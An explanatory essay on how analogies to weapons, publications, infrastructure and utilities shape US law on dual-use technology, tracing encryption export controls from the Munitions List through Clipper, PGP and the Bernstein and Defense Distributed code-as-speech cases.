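# How analogies shape policy on dual-use technology: encryption, gene editing, surveillance tools and AI

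## What happens when a new technology is compared to a weapon, a publication, infrastructure or a utility?

Dual-use technology can be used for both good and harm. A centrifuge can enrich uranium for a power station or, if it runs for longer, for a bomb. A laboratory that grows a virus to make a vaccine could also grow it to spread it. Export law uses the term more narrowly. *General Information*, from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, applies it to items that have civil uses as well as military, terrorist or weapons-of-mass-destruction uses. Encryption, gene editing, surveillance software and artificial intelligence (AI) are all dual-use in the broad sense, and some versions of each also meet the narrower definition.

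Legislators rarely anticipate dual-use technologies, so when one arrives, officials and judges ask what it resembles, and people with a stake in the answer offer comparisons. In American disputes, new technologies are often compared to a weapon, a publication, infrastructure, or a utility such as water or electricity. Each of these already has its own body of law, and officials and judges who accept a comparison tend to apply much of that law to the new technology.

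### Analogy, reference class and framing

An analogy is an argument that because two things are alike in some respects, they are alike in another, or that people should treat them alike. The familiar thing is the source and the new thing is the target. In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) defines two things as analogous when the same system of relations holds in both, whether or not they look alike. Mapping means working out which part of the source corresponds to which part of the target.

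Electric scooters reached city streets in large numbers around 2018. A town council with no rule for them might compare them with mopeds. The parts correspond (motor to engine, rider to rider), and so do the relations between them. In both cases a motor carries the rider faster than people on foot expect, and collisions injure pedestrians. Moped riders need a licence for that reason, so the council infers that scooter riders need one too. Gentner calls this a candidate inference because it may not be true of the target, here the scooter. If the council had started from the bicycle, it would have noticed the scooter's light frame and modest speed and inferred that riders need no licence. Governments did classify scooters differently. British law treated them as motor vehicles, which left private owners unable to ride them lawfully on public roads, while Germany in 2019 created a new category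 that required an insurance plate but no licence.

A similarity is relevant if it bears causally or morally on the conclusion. A scooter's speed and weight are relevant to whether it should need a licence, but its handlebars are not. People are not especially good at telling relevant similarities from irrelevant ones when they search their memories. In one experiment that Gentner describes, participants built a persuasive analogy for a new scenario and could draw on popular films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the scenario matched a film in both surface details and underlying relations, 70 percent used the film. When only the relations matched, 30 percent did. Experts do better in their own field, and the experiment did not test legislators, but it gives some reason to expect that the first comparison legislators consider will be based on surface resemblance.

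The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* distinguishes between using an analogy to suggest ideas worth examining and using it as a reason for a conclusion. If the moped comparison prompts the council to ask about braking distances, it has been useful even if the council ends up rejecting licences. The comparison has to meet a higher standard as an argument for licences.

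The term "reference class" comes from statistics. To estimate how likely an event is in a new case, a forecaster picks a group of past cases and uses the frequency in that group. Suppose a city's hospitals treat 2 serious injuries per million bicycle trips and 12 per million moped trips. A planner who expects ten million scooter trips will forecast 20 injuries based on bicycles or 120 based on mopeds. Every new case belongs to many groups (a scooter is a two-wheeler, often a rented vehicle, and something teenagers ride), and the injury rates alone are not enough to determine which group is right. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The planner can at least check the forecast by counting the injuries after a year.

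In public argument, people also use the term loosely to mean the group a new thing should be placed in when judging or regulating it. A councillor who says that scooters are basically bicycles is using it this way. The injury count is relevant to that claim but cannot refute it, because the councillor may mean only that the law should treat the two alike.

Framing an issue means presenting it so that some of its features stand out and others recede. An analogy is one way to do this. A councillor who talks about clean transport and an opponent who talks about clutter on the pavement can also frame the same issue differently without comparing it to anything. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, builds on the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, who argued in 1980 that understanding one thing in terms of another highlights some aspects of it and hides the rest. Describing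 AI development as a race, for example, emphasizes speed and plays down safety. Stone also cautions that scholars in different fields use "frame" to mean different things, and that some credit frames with effects the original theories do not support.

### What each comparison brings with it

The table gives the position in US law, in simplified form.

| The technology is like | Default rule | Who bears the burden of proof | Responsible body | Usual remedy |
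|---|---|---|---|---|
| a weapon | No export without a licence | The exporter, who must satisfy the government | State Department | Refusal of the licence; fines and prison for exporting without one |
| a publication | Anyone may publish | The government, which must justify a ban to a judge | The courts; no licensing agency | Damages or prosecution after publication |
| infrastructure | The operator may run it but must keep it safe and working | The government, to impose a duty; then the operator, to show compliance | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency; regulators for each sector | Security standards, incident reports, emergency help |
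| a utility | The company must serve every customer on regulated terms | The company, if it wants to raise prices or stop serving | State utility commissions; federal energy and communications regulators | Orders to serve, price limits, refunds |

The burden of proof probably matters most for a new technology. Whoever bears it loses if there isn't enough evidence, and early on there nearly always isn't, because nobody yet knows how often criminals will use the technology or how much good it will do. An official who has to prove harm will usually fail at that stage, and so will an exporter who has to prove safety.

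Exporters need the State Department's approval to send abroad any item on the US Munitions List, the department's list of goods it controls as arms. The department may refuse whenever it considers refusal good for world peace, national security or foreign policy, or "otherwise advisable", according to *General Policies and Processes* in the eCFR, the government's online text of the rules. Manufacturers of listed goods must register even if they never export, and a single sale abroad counts as being in the business of exporting.

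Publications are allowed by default. US courts call a government ban on speech before publication a prior restraint, and they rarely allow one. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a ban. But this protection has limits in areas close to dual-use technology. In 1979 a federal judge blocked *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case that September, after another paper had printed similar material.

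A US federal statute defines critical infrastructure as systems whose loss would debilitate the country's security, economy or public health. Regulators of these systems worry far more about failure than about access. Much of the regulation is voluntary, and it tends to become stricter after an accident. When a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, a main fuel line to the East Coast, in May 2021, the Transportation Security Administration had only voluntary guidelines for pipeline companies. Within weeks it ordered them to report cyber incidents.

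Utility regulation addresses a different worry, that customers have no other supplier. The Supreme Court accepted the principle in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), when it let Illinois cap what Chicago's grain warehouses could charge, reasoning that their owners had put the property to a use in which the public had an interest. A modern electricity company has to serve everyone in its area at reasonable and non-discriminatory rates, and at a hearing on an increase in a federally regulated rate, it must show that the increase is just.

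### One program under four sets of rules

Suppose an engineer in Ohio writes a program called Flock, which lets twenty small drones fly together without colliding. Clinics could use it to move blood samples, but a militia could also use it to send twenty grenades at once. A network of clinics in Kenya asks her for a copy.

If Flock is a weapon, she has to register with the State Department, apply for a licence and wait. The comparison is plausible because in 2024 the Munitions List covered flight control systems that let drones swarm, defined there as interacting to avoid collisions and stay together. Selling to a clinic does not exempt her, because under the eCFR's *Policy on designating or determining defense articles and services*, a buyer's civilian or military purpose is not, by itself, a factor in whether the munitions rules apply. She would also need approval to show the controlled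 code to a Kenyan colleague in her own office.

If the law treats Flock as a publication, she can post the source code that afternoon, and both the clinics and the militia can download it. To stop her, an official has to persuade a judge that the harm is grave and imminent.

If regulators treat Flock as infrastructure because hospitals in five states now rely on it every night, hardly anyone cares about the Kenyan request. Regulators want to know what happens when the program crashes overnight, how its developer tests her updates, and how quickly she will report a security breach.

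If Flock is treated as a utility because aviation authorities accept no other program and every delivery firm needs it to fly, she must serve any firm in her territory that pays the published rate, including a competitor. She also needs permission to shut down. She has no duty to serve the clinics in Kenya, which are outside that territory.

Comparing code to a weapon focuses on what it can do, to a publication on the fact that it is text, to infrastructure on who depends on it, and to a utility on whether its users have an alternative. All of these comparisons can be accurate for the same code, so showing that one is accurate does not rule out the others. An electricity grid is both infrastructure and a utility, without much conflict. A program that is both a weapon and a publication is harder to regulate, because weapons rules require permission in advance and publication rules forbid the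 government to require it.

In the United States, broadband companies' legal duties towards their customers have changed repeatedly, while their networks have carried traffic in much the same way. In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission classed internet access as a telecommunications service, a category with utility-style duties. It reversed that decision in 2017 and restored the classification in 2024, but a federal appeals court struck down the 2024 decision in January 2025.

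### How a comparison turns into a rule

A comparison has no legal force until somebody acts on it. Matthijs Maas, a researcher who surveyed the process in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, identifies five stages at which metaphors act on a technology: invention, the academic study of its effects, the regulatory agenda, the making of policy, and the response of legislatures and courts. (Maas uses "metaphor" and "analogy" almost interchangeably, because people seem to process them in similar ways.)

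Two of these stages, invention and study, come before any rule is made. During invention, a comparison can hold the interest of engineers and investors or drive them away. Calling electric cars "computers on wheels" helped to keep engineers committed after General Motors cancelled its EV1. In the Soviet Union, ideologists rejected the comparison between people and machines, and researchers turned from thinking machines to software for managing large systems. The Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. During study, a comparison affects who studies the technology. After scholars likened program code to legal text, more lawyers took an interest in how code affects people.

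Comparisons help set the agenda by affecting how much legislators care about an issue. Campaigners against blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines emphasised the injuries these weapons cause, and states agreed to treaties against both. The same approach has been less effective for the campaign against "killer robots". Labels can also help build a coalition, sometimes because they are vague. Groups that disagree about what "ethical AI" means can still sign the same statement supporting it. Legal theorists call this an incompletely theorised agreement, in which the parties agree on what to do without agreeing on why.

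The next step is to assign the technology a legal category, which leads to most of the consequences in the table. Early debates about nanotechnology drew on asbestos and on genetically modified crops. An official thinking of asbestos will ask about workers' lungs, while one thinking of modified crops will ask about labels and consumer choice. When plaintiffs complained of censorship by search engines in the mid-2000s, US courts tended to treat search results like a newspaper's editorials, which put the engines in the publication class. Social media firms know what is at stake in such labels, and have long resisted being called "media companies" in favour of "technology companies". People also disagree about how to classify data. Those who call it oil imply that it belongs to whoever extracts it, while those who call it a public utility want public investment and new institutions to look after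 it.

Comparing a technology to something familiar usually implies which agency should be responsible for it. For over a decade the US military described computer networks as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* summarises Maas's view that this language helped to justify the military's role in cybersecurity and the creation of US Cyber Command. The evidence supports little more than that, since the armed forces had their own networks to defend against attack and might have built such a command under any name. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, in a passage that Maas quotes, observes that "information superhighway" instead suggests infrastructure that the nation pays for and the federal government regulates.

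Some advocates ask for a copy of an existing institution instead of placing the technology in a category. An essay from the Rockefeller Foundation compares two such requests. People who want "an FDA for AI", after the US Food and Drug Administration, propose that a government body inspect and approve each application. Those who want "an MPAA for AI", after the film industry's trade association and its ratings, propose that companies regulate themselves. The essay criticizes both models for assuming a distinct industry with distinct products, when AI is spreading through every industry.

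Maas does not treat any of these effects as irresistible. In a 2011 experiment, people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured law-and-order responses. Those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health measures, but most of them still preferred law and order.

Maas's stages describe where in the policy process a comparison is used. Yuen Foong Khong, a political scientist, looked instead at how a comparison helps the person deciding. In *Analogies at War* (1992), a study of the American decisions of 1965 to escalate in Vietnam, Khong argues that an analogy performs six diagnostic tasks. It helps decision-makers define the situation, assess the stakes and find a prescription. It then helps them judge how likely each option is to succeed, whether it is morally right and what its dangers are.

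Suppose a State Department official thinks of Flock as a missile guidance kit. The official then sees a proliferation problem, with the lives of soldiers and civilians at stake, and concludes that Flock should require a licence. Controls on missile parts have slowed some countries' programs, so the official expects this one to work. Selling guidance kits to anyone who wants them would be plainly wrong, so the official judges unrestricted sales of Flock to be wrong too, and sees the main danger as a foreign supplier stepping in. The official has now answered all six questions without learning much about Flock. The prediction that controls will work is doubtful, because missile parts come from a limited number of factories and leave by ship or plane, whereas anyone who has Flock can copy it in seconds. A comparison can be sound on the stakes and misleading on the chances of success, and an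 official who takes all six answers from it at once may not notice where it fails.

### The two American export-control regimes

The United States has two systems of export control, which makes the weapon comparison less simple than it appears in the table. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021), a study for members of Congress, traces both to the 1940s. Congress let the president control exports of munitions in 1940, extended the power to civilian goods during the war, and passed a comprehensive peacetime law in 1949. Today the State Department controls munitions under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, and the Commerce Department controls dual-use goods, along with some less sensitive military ones, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

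| | Munitions control | Dual-use control |
|---|---|---|
| Office | Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (State) | Bureau of Industry and Security (Commerce) |
| List | US Munitions List | Commerce Control List |
| What makes a licence necessary | The item itself, for nearly every destination | The item, the country, the buyer and the use |
| Registration | Every manufacturer, with a yearly fee | None |
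| Foreign product with US parts inside | Controlled if it contains any listed part | Usually controlled only above 25 percent controlled US content |

Under munitions control, Flock would need an export licence for both Norway and Kenya. Under dual-use control, its author would look up the program's classification, check it against a chart of countries, and then ask who the buyer is and what they want it for. She might well need no licence for the clinics but need one for a Kenyan arms maker.

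The two systems therefore affect very different shares of trade. Fergusson and colleagues report that only 0.4 percent of US exports by value needed a Commerce licence in 2019, although the great majority were subject to Commerce's rules in some way. Of the roughly 33,000 applications for physical goods that year, the bureau approved 85 percent, denied just over 1 percent, and returned most of the rest without action.

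Dual-use controls can still restrict trade severely, mostly by limiting who may buy and by delaying licences. Commerce keeps an Entity List of organisations to which exporters may not ship without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY 2025 Annual Report* counts only 16 new licences for listed companies in the second to fourth quarters of 2025, against more than 2,100 under President Biden. That compares nine months with a whole term, but the drop is still steep. For a customer with a deadline, a long delay is not much better than a refusal. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* gives an average wait of 38 days in fiscal 2023 and, from chip-industry data, 76 days in the first half of 2025 for certain chip exports, some of them to close allies. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Center for Strategic and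 International Studies, found that more than half of the exporters who answered put their average wait above 180 days, twice the statutory benchmark. Firms with grievances are more likely to answer such surveys, so the true average may well be lower.

Both regimes cover more than shipments across a border. If a company in Ohio shows controlled technology to a foreign national who works there, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and it matters especially to laboratories and software firms, whose staff come from many countries.

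The regimes also differ over foreign availability, meaning whether the buyer could get an equivalent product elsewhere. Since 1969 Congress has told the government to consider this when controlling dual-use goods. Under Commerce's rules, an item counts as available abroad if a non-US source can supply it in comparable quality and in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. An exporter who proves this can sometimes overturn a refusal. The State Department can refuse a license whenever refusal seems advisable, so it can block an item that foreign firms sell freely.

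Which list an item belongs to therefore matters a good deal, and the rules for deciding this rely on analogy. An item that the Munitions List does not name can still count as a defense article if it offers "the equivalent performance capabilities" of one that the list does name. In effect, the regulation makes performance the relevant similarity and sets aside the customer's purpose, which many exporters would rather argue about. An exporter in doubt can ask the State Department for a ruling, known as a commodity jurisdiction determination. The department consults Defense and Commerce, and under the eCFR text it considers the item's form, its function and performance, and the history of its design and use. The exporter can appeal the ruling twice, both times to more senior State Department officials.

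Moving items from one list to the other affects how many applications exporters file. From 2013 the Obama administration shifted many less sensitive military parts from the Munitions List to a new group on the Commerce list. According to Fergusson and colleagues, between 2010 and 2018 the State Department's caseload fell by 56 percent, Commerce's rose by 55 percent, and the combined total dropped from 104,133 applications to 71,294. The total fell partly because many of the parts now qualified for a Commerce exception for shipments to low-risk countries, so their makers no longer had to apply to either department.

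## Why did the United States treat encryption as a weapon, and why did it stop?

Encryption moved from the Munitions List to the Commerce list in 1996, the same move those military parts made. The change did little on its own, and American companies had to wait until 2000 to sell strong encryption abroad with few restrictions.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits (0s and 1s), and an eavesdropper without it can try every possible key. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so there are about a trillion 40-bit keys and 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys. In 1992 a personal computer could try every 40-bit key in about a month, according to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005). The same machine would have needed more than 5,000 years for 56 bits and far longer than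 the age of the universe for 128 bits. Intelligence agencies can use many faster machines at once, so much of the fight over exports was about how long a key had to be to keep a message secret from them.

### From atomic secrets to munitions

Until the 1970s the American government had cryptography largely to itself. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met communicate privately. A year later the government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit cipher based on IBM's work, for its own unclassified data, and businesses began using it too.

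The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, first tried to control encryption research on the model of atomic energy. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information on how to make nuclear weapons is "born classified", meaning it is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen with no government contract thought of it. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study requested by Congress, describes two incidents. An NSA employee warned an engineering society that a talk by Hellman's group at Stanford might break export law. The researchers consulted the university's lawyers and gave the talk anyway. The agency also put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, and later lifted it.

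The NSA also hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on publishing. The committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily show the agency their papers before publishing them. That arrangement began in 1980, and by 1996 the agency had asked for only a few changes.

The comparison with atomic weapons had an obvious weakness. Building a bomb takes uranium or plutonium as well as knowledge, and governments can guard those materials. Someone who knows how a cipher works needs only a computer to use it. Governments could therefore have controlled encryption only by keeping the ideas secret, and the main ones were already in print.

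The government could control encryption products more easily than ideas about encryption. The State Department had put all encryption on the Munitions List after the Second World War, when nearly all buyers were soldiers, spies or diplomats. Even then, the category was too broad. Diffie and Landau write that a simple civilian voice scrambler is related to a military cipher machine in the way a glowing watch dial is related to an atomic bomb. The category became harder to defend once banks and computer networks also needed encryption.

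Because encryption was classed as a munition, sellers needed a separate licence for each sale and had to name the final customer. Software companies often sold through resellers and did not know who that customer was, and they could wait months for a decision on a licence.

Officials tried to separate civilian from military encryption by strength, much as one might separate hunting rifles from artillery by calibre. The weapon comparison fitted worst here, because hunters don't need artillery, but a bank that moves a billion dollars needs a cipher as strong as one that protects a top-secret message.

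No law restricted encryption inside the United States, but the export rules weakened it there too. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and separate versions for home and foreign customers were expensive. Froomkin (1996) reports in *It Came From Planet Clipper*, a law review article, that Netscape's browser used 128-bit keys in its domestic version and 40-bit keys in its export version, while Windows 95 came with no encryption at all. Froomkin thought the policy had at least bought the government time.

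### Forty bits, a printed book and a chip

The 40-bit limit came from a 1992 deal between the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software. Products that used either of two RSA ciphers with keys no longer than 40 bits would get quick export approval. Neither side can have been very happy with this. A month's protection is too short for personnel files, and even weak encryption was a problem for the NSA if enough people used it, because interception equipment has to select which messages to record within a fraction of a second.

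In 2015 researchers found that many browsers and websites still supported weak export-grade keys after the rules that produced them had ended. Attackers could force a connection to use these keys, break them in hours and steal passwords. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history published by the think tank New America, traces the flaw directly to the practice of making separate export versions.

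In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Someone posted it on the internet, copies spread abroad, and the Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for possible export violations. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the program's source code, the text that programmers write and read, as a book. It chose a typeface that scanners could read easily, so a buyer in another country could scan the pages and run the text through a compiler, which turns source code into the object code that a computer runs. The buyer would then have a working copy of PGP. The government never challenged the book.

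The investigation ended without charges or an explanation. Diffie and Landau suspect that the book was part of the reason. Reinhold (1999), in *Strong Cryptography*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, gives another plausible reason, that prosecutors apparently could not establish who had exported the program.

In 1992 AT&T announced an encrypted telephone for the mass market, and the government worried about losing its ability to wiretap. In April 1993 the White House proposed an alternative, the Clipper chip, which offered strong encryption with 80-bit keys. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key, an arrangement known as key escrow. Froomkin objects to the term because escrow normally protects the parties to a deal, and this version served the police.

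Each chip had a serial number and its own permanent key. The Commerce Department's standards institute and the Treasury would each hold half of that key, so that neither could listen in alone. When two Clipper phones connected, they agreed on a temporary key for the call. Each phone also sent a copy of the temporary key encrypted with its chip's permanent key, along with the chip's serial number. An FBI agent with a wiretap order could read the serial number with special equipment, ask both agencies for their halves, recover the temporary key and decrypt the call. The agent could also decrypt every later call on that phone.

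The government asked for public comments and received 320, of which two were favourable. In a poll in early 1994, 80 percent of Americans opposed the Clipper chip. That summer Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, showed that a user could get round the block of data by trial and error, keeping the strong encryption while shutting the government out. The government had adopted Clipper as a voluntary standard, but hardly anyone bought the chip.

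### The retreat, 1996 to 2000

The National Research Council's study came out in the summer of 1996. Thirteen of the panel's sixteen members had security clearances, and so many members were former officials that opponents of the policy expected the panel to back the administration. Instead, the panel concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm, and that companies should be able to export DES products easily. It also found that people could debate the policy sensibly without classified information, which made it harder for officials to say that critics would agree if they knew the secrets.

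That autumn the administration moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department but kept many of the old controls. The State Department's licensing staff and files moved too. President Clinton's order gave the Justice Department a vote on encryption exports, and the usual Commerce rules on foreign availability did not apply. For two years companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop "key recovery", a new name for key escrow. The government dropped that condition in September 1998.

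The United States then tried to get other countries to adopt similar controls. In December 1998 it persuaded the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, to control exports of mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. Members could apply the rule as they saw fit, and several, including Germany and Canada, announced liberal policies.

Representative Bob Goodlatte had been promoting the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act since 1996. By 1999 the bill had 258 sponsors in the House, a majority but short of the 290 votes needed to override a veto if every member voted. Five committees approved it that year, but two of them, Armed Services and Intelligence, had rewritten it so that strict controls could continue, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Encryption Export Controls*. The House Rules Committee still had to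 choose which version would go to a vote.

On 16 September 1999 Vice President Al Gore, who had championed the Clipper chip, announced that export rules would mostly stop depending on key length. The new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. Widely sold "retail" products of any strength could go to almost any country after a single technical review, which the government was supposed to finish in thirty days. Exporters still needed licences for many sales to foreign governments, and products meant to protect communications infrastructure did not count as retail. Anyone could post freely available source code online after notifying the Commerce Department. Foreign nationals at American firms no longer needed a licence to work on encryption.

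The government had kept control where interception mattered most, since other countries' communication systems are the NSA's main target. By acting through regulations, it also kept the power to reverse its decision. The administration loosened the rules further that July, dropping licence requirements for exports to the European Union and several other allies.

### The book and the diskette

In 1994 Phil Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that contains source code for several ciphers, and a floppy disk holding the same code. The department replied that anyone could export the book, but that the disk was a defense article, in effect a weapon, and needed a licence.

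Karn sued, and in 1996 a federal judge in Washington dismissed the case. The Arms Export Control Act barred the judge from reviewing the classification itself. For the free speech claim, the judge applied a test from *United States v. O'Brien*, a 1968 Supreme Court case about a man who had burned his draft card. Under that test, the government may regulate conduct that includes some expression if it has the constitutional power to do so, and if the rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts speech no more than necessary.

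The judge found that officials controlled the disk because machine-readable code would make it easier for foreign intelligence services to encrypt their messages, not because of what the code or its comments expressed. Karn replied that the restriction achieved nothing because the ciphers were already available abroad or were weak enough for the NSA to break. The judge treated this as a disagreement about foreign policy and declined to rule on it.

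The distinction between book and disk had a practical basis. Someone with the disk could compile the code at once, while a reader of the book had to type or scan it first, and probably correct mistakes. That is a real obstacle for an ordinary user, but a clerk at a foreign intelligence service could perhaps do it in a day, so the rule was least effective against the people it was meant to stop. After encryption moved to Commerce, Karn applied again and was refused again. The court then ordered a hearing on whether the disk and the printed code differed in any way that mattered to someone who wanted a working encryption system. The Congressional Research Service mentions the order in its January 2001 update but gives no result.

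### Is source code speech?

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a cipher he had written. Under the export rules, posting the source code online counted as an export, so he needed a licence. He argued that the licence requirement was a prior restraint on speech, and a federal district court in California agreed. In May 1999 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld that decision by two to one.

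The majority first concluded that source code is expression, at least as cryptographers use it, because they read and review one another's code and use it to test ideas. The code was protected even though a computer could run it once compiled. The judges gave no opinion on object code, which might be different.

They then examined the licensing system, which let officials refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. The majority called this standard "little better than no constraint at all". *Freedman v. Maryland*, an earlier Supreme Court case about film censorship, requires three safeguards in a licensing system for speech. The censor must decide within a fixed time, a court must be able to review the decision quickly, and the censor must be the one to go to court and prove the case. The encryption rules had none of these. The judges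 also found the rules too closely connected to strike down only the part on source code, so their decision threatened the controls on encryption software and hardware as well.

The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, compared source code to a building tool. He argued that academics might share it to show what they had built, but most people used it to protect their messages, so regulating it was not regulating speech.

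On 30 September 1999, two weeks after Gore's announcement, the Ninth Circuit granted the government's request for a rehearing by a larger panel and withdrew the majority's opinion. The rehearing never took place. In early 2000 the Commerce Department told Bernstein that he could post his code under the new rules, and the case ended without a binding ruling.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, had a similar problem. The Commerce Department told him he could export a textbook chapter containing encryption code but needed a licence to post the programs on his website. He lost in 1998, when a district judge called source code "inherently functional". In April 2000 another federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, reversed that decision and compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. It held that the First Amendment protects source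 code, but that courts should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The government would also have to show that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it. The judges did not decide whether the encryption rules met that standard, and sent the case back for the lower court to consider the January 2000 rules.

### Later courts

In 2001 a third appeals court, the Second Circuit, agreed that code can be speech, even object code, but still ruled against the person who published it. Eric Corley had posted DeCSS, a program that unlocks the encryption on DVDs, and film studios sued him under a copyright law that bans such tools. The judges upheld the law, which applied to DeCSS because of what the program could make a computer do. Courts now treated code as speech, but its publishers did not have the near-total protection from advance restrictions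 that newspapers enjoy.

The next long dispute was over files for making guns with a 3D printer, which the Texas company Defense Distributed publishes. The company sued the State Department, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Certpool's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al*. The company later settled with the federal government. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state who is not a licensed gun manufacturer, according to the Richmond Journal of Law and Technology's *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026). The company challenged that law too.

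In February 2026 the Third Circuit, the appeals court that covers New Jersey, rejected the comparison between code and a musical score in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Writing for the panel, Krause (2026) reasoned that playing music is always expressive, whereas some code only makes a machine do something. Krause found a closer match in the navigational chart, which conveys information but which courts have treated more like a compass than a book. A publisher must therefore show that a particular use of code communicates ideas before the First Amendment applies. Courts should look at the kind of code, who is communicating with whom, and why. Defense Distributed had listed its file types without explaining what the files expressed, and had turned down a chance to amend its complaint.

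Krause's objection to the score analogy is a good one, because the Sixth Circuit extended its reasoning about code that programmers read to source code in general. The chart analogy also has a weakness, because the leading chart cases were about whether a publisher must pay for an accident caused by a faulty chart, not whether a state may make it a crime to share a chart.

The company's lawyers have asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Blackman and Flores (2026) argue that the Sixth and Third Circuits consider the code's function at different stages. The Sixth Circuit applies the First Amendment first, then requires the government to justify its rule, and the government can use the code's function as part of its argument. The Third Circuit considers function at the start and requires the publisher to prove that the code expresses something. The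 latest entry on the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) is the state's brief of 25 November 2026 opposing review.

### Why the government gave way

Diffie and Landau attribute the reversal to several pressures. The internet created a demand for encryption that officials could not ignore and made information harder to stop at a border. The controls were also designed for software from an identifiable company, so they worked badly against open-source programs, which volunteers in many countries write and anyone can copy. If an open-source operating system left the United States without encryption, foreign programmers could add it.

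Foreign competition made the controls less effective and more expensive for the American economy. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, projected losses of between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. That range is very wide, and industry had an interest in high estimates. A George Washington University study in June 1999 provided better evidence. It counted more than 500 foreign companies making or distributing encryption products in nearly 70 countries, and found that their products were on average about as good as American ones.

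The military also wanted looser rules because it hoped to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, and companies would not build strong security into products they could not export. Gore, who was running for president, needed Silicon Valley's support. The government also feared that the Supreme Court would strike down the controls.

Of these pressures, European policy is the hardest to assess. Many Europeans had concluded from reports about Echelon, an American-led interception network, that the United States was spying on their companies, and their governments became less willing to follow the American lead on encryption. But the European Union announced the end of its internal controls in June 2000, five months after the American rules changed. That decision can explain the further relaxation in July, but not Gore's earlier announcement.

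Diffie and Landau also describe how the government's framing worked against it. Officials did not want to discuss spying on friendly countries, so they defended the controls by talking about terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles. That committed them to proposals suited to the police, such as access to one suspect's messages under a court order. As the proposals became less useful to the NSA, which wanted to collect foreign communications in bulk, the intelligence agencies supported them less vocally.

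Kehl and colleagues give more credit to persuasion. They describe a campaign by privacy groups, companies and technical experts that made the case for strong encryption and won. The dates lend some support to the stronger claim that the free-speech argument was decisive. The Ninth Circuit ruled in Bernstein four months before Gore's announcement, and the new rules then gave the government grounds to have the case dismissed. The rules' special treatment of source code also looks like a response to the ruling.

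But the free-speech argument cannot explain much of the rest. The government had already loosened the rules in 1996 and 1998, before any appeals court had ruled. Most of what it freed in 2000 was finished commercial software, which the Ninth Circuit had not ruled was speech. The rules also still required programmers to notify the government when they posted source code, a requirement that Diffie and Landau think may itself be an unconstitutional prior restraint. If the government had accepted the speech argument, it would probably have dropped that requirement.

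Diffie and Landau's account covers more of the facts, but it does not settle how much each pressure mattered. Most of the pressures had been building for years, and officials had long maintained that they should not help encryption to spread even if foreigners could buy it elsewhere. Three things were new in 1999: the court ruling, the presidential campaign and a SAFE bill on its way to the House floor. Because all three came within months of one another, it is impossible to tell from the record which was decisive, or whether the government would have given way without the commercial pressure behind them. Diffie and Landau were not neutral either. Diffie had testified to Congress against Clipper, and both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company. Public accounts also reveal little about the NSA's reasoning. The agency may have expected to get round encryption by other means. Leaks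 in 2013 revealed that it had worked to undermine internet security, but not what its officials were thinking in 1999.

A few weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption. Neither the Bush administration nor any other member of Congress joined him, and he quietly dropped the idea. Diffie and Landau argue that he found no support because the agencies were learning more about terrorists from who was contacting whom than from what they said, and encrypting a message does not usually hide its sender and recipient.

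## Is an encrypted phone like a locked safe?

Once Americans could buy and sell strong encryption more or less freely, the argument over it moved from export offices to criminal courts. A detective may have a suspect's phone and a valid warrant to search it but be unable to read its contents. Judges have few rules for that situation, so they turn to the many rules about locked objects and ask which object the phone resembles.

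### Car, conduit, safe or house

In *The Metaphor Is the Key*, a 1995 article on whether the Constitution would let Congress make key escrow compulsory, Froomkin considered whether an encryption system is like a car, a conduit such as a telephone line, a safe, or a house. American law protects these to very different degrees.

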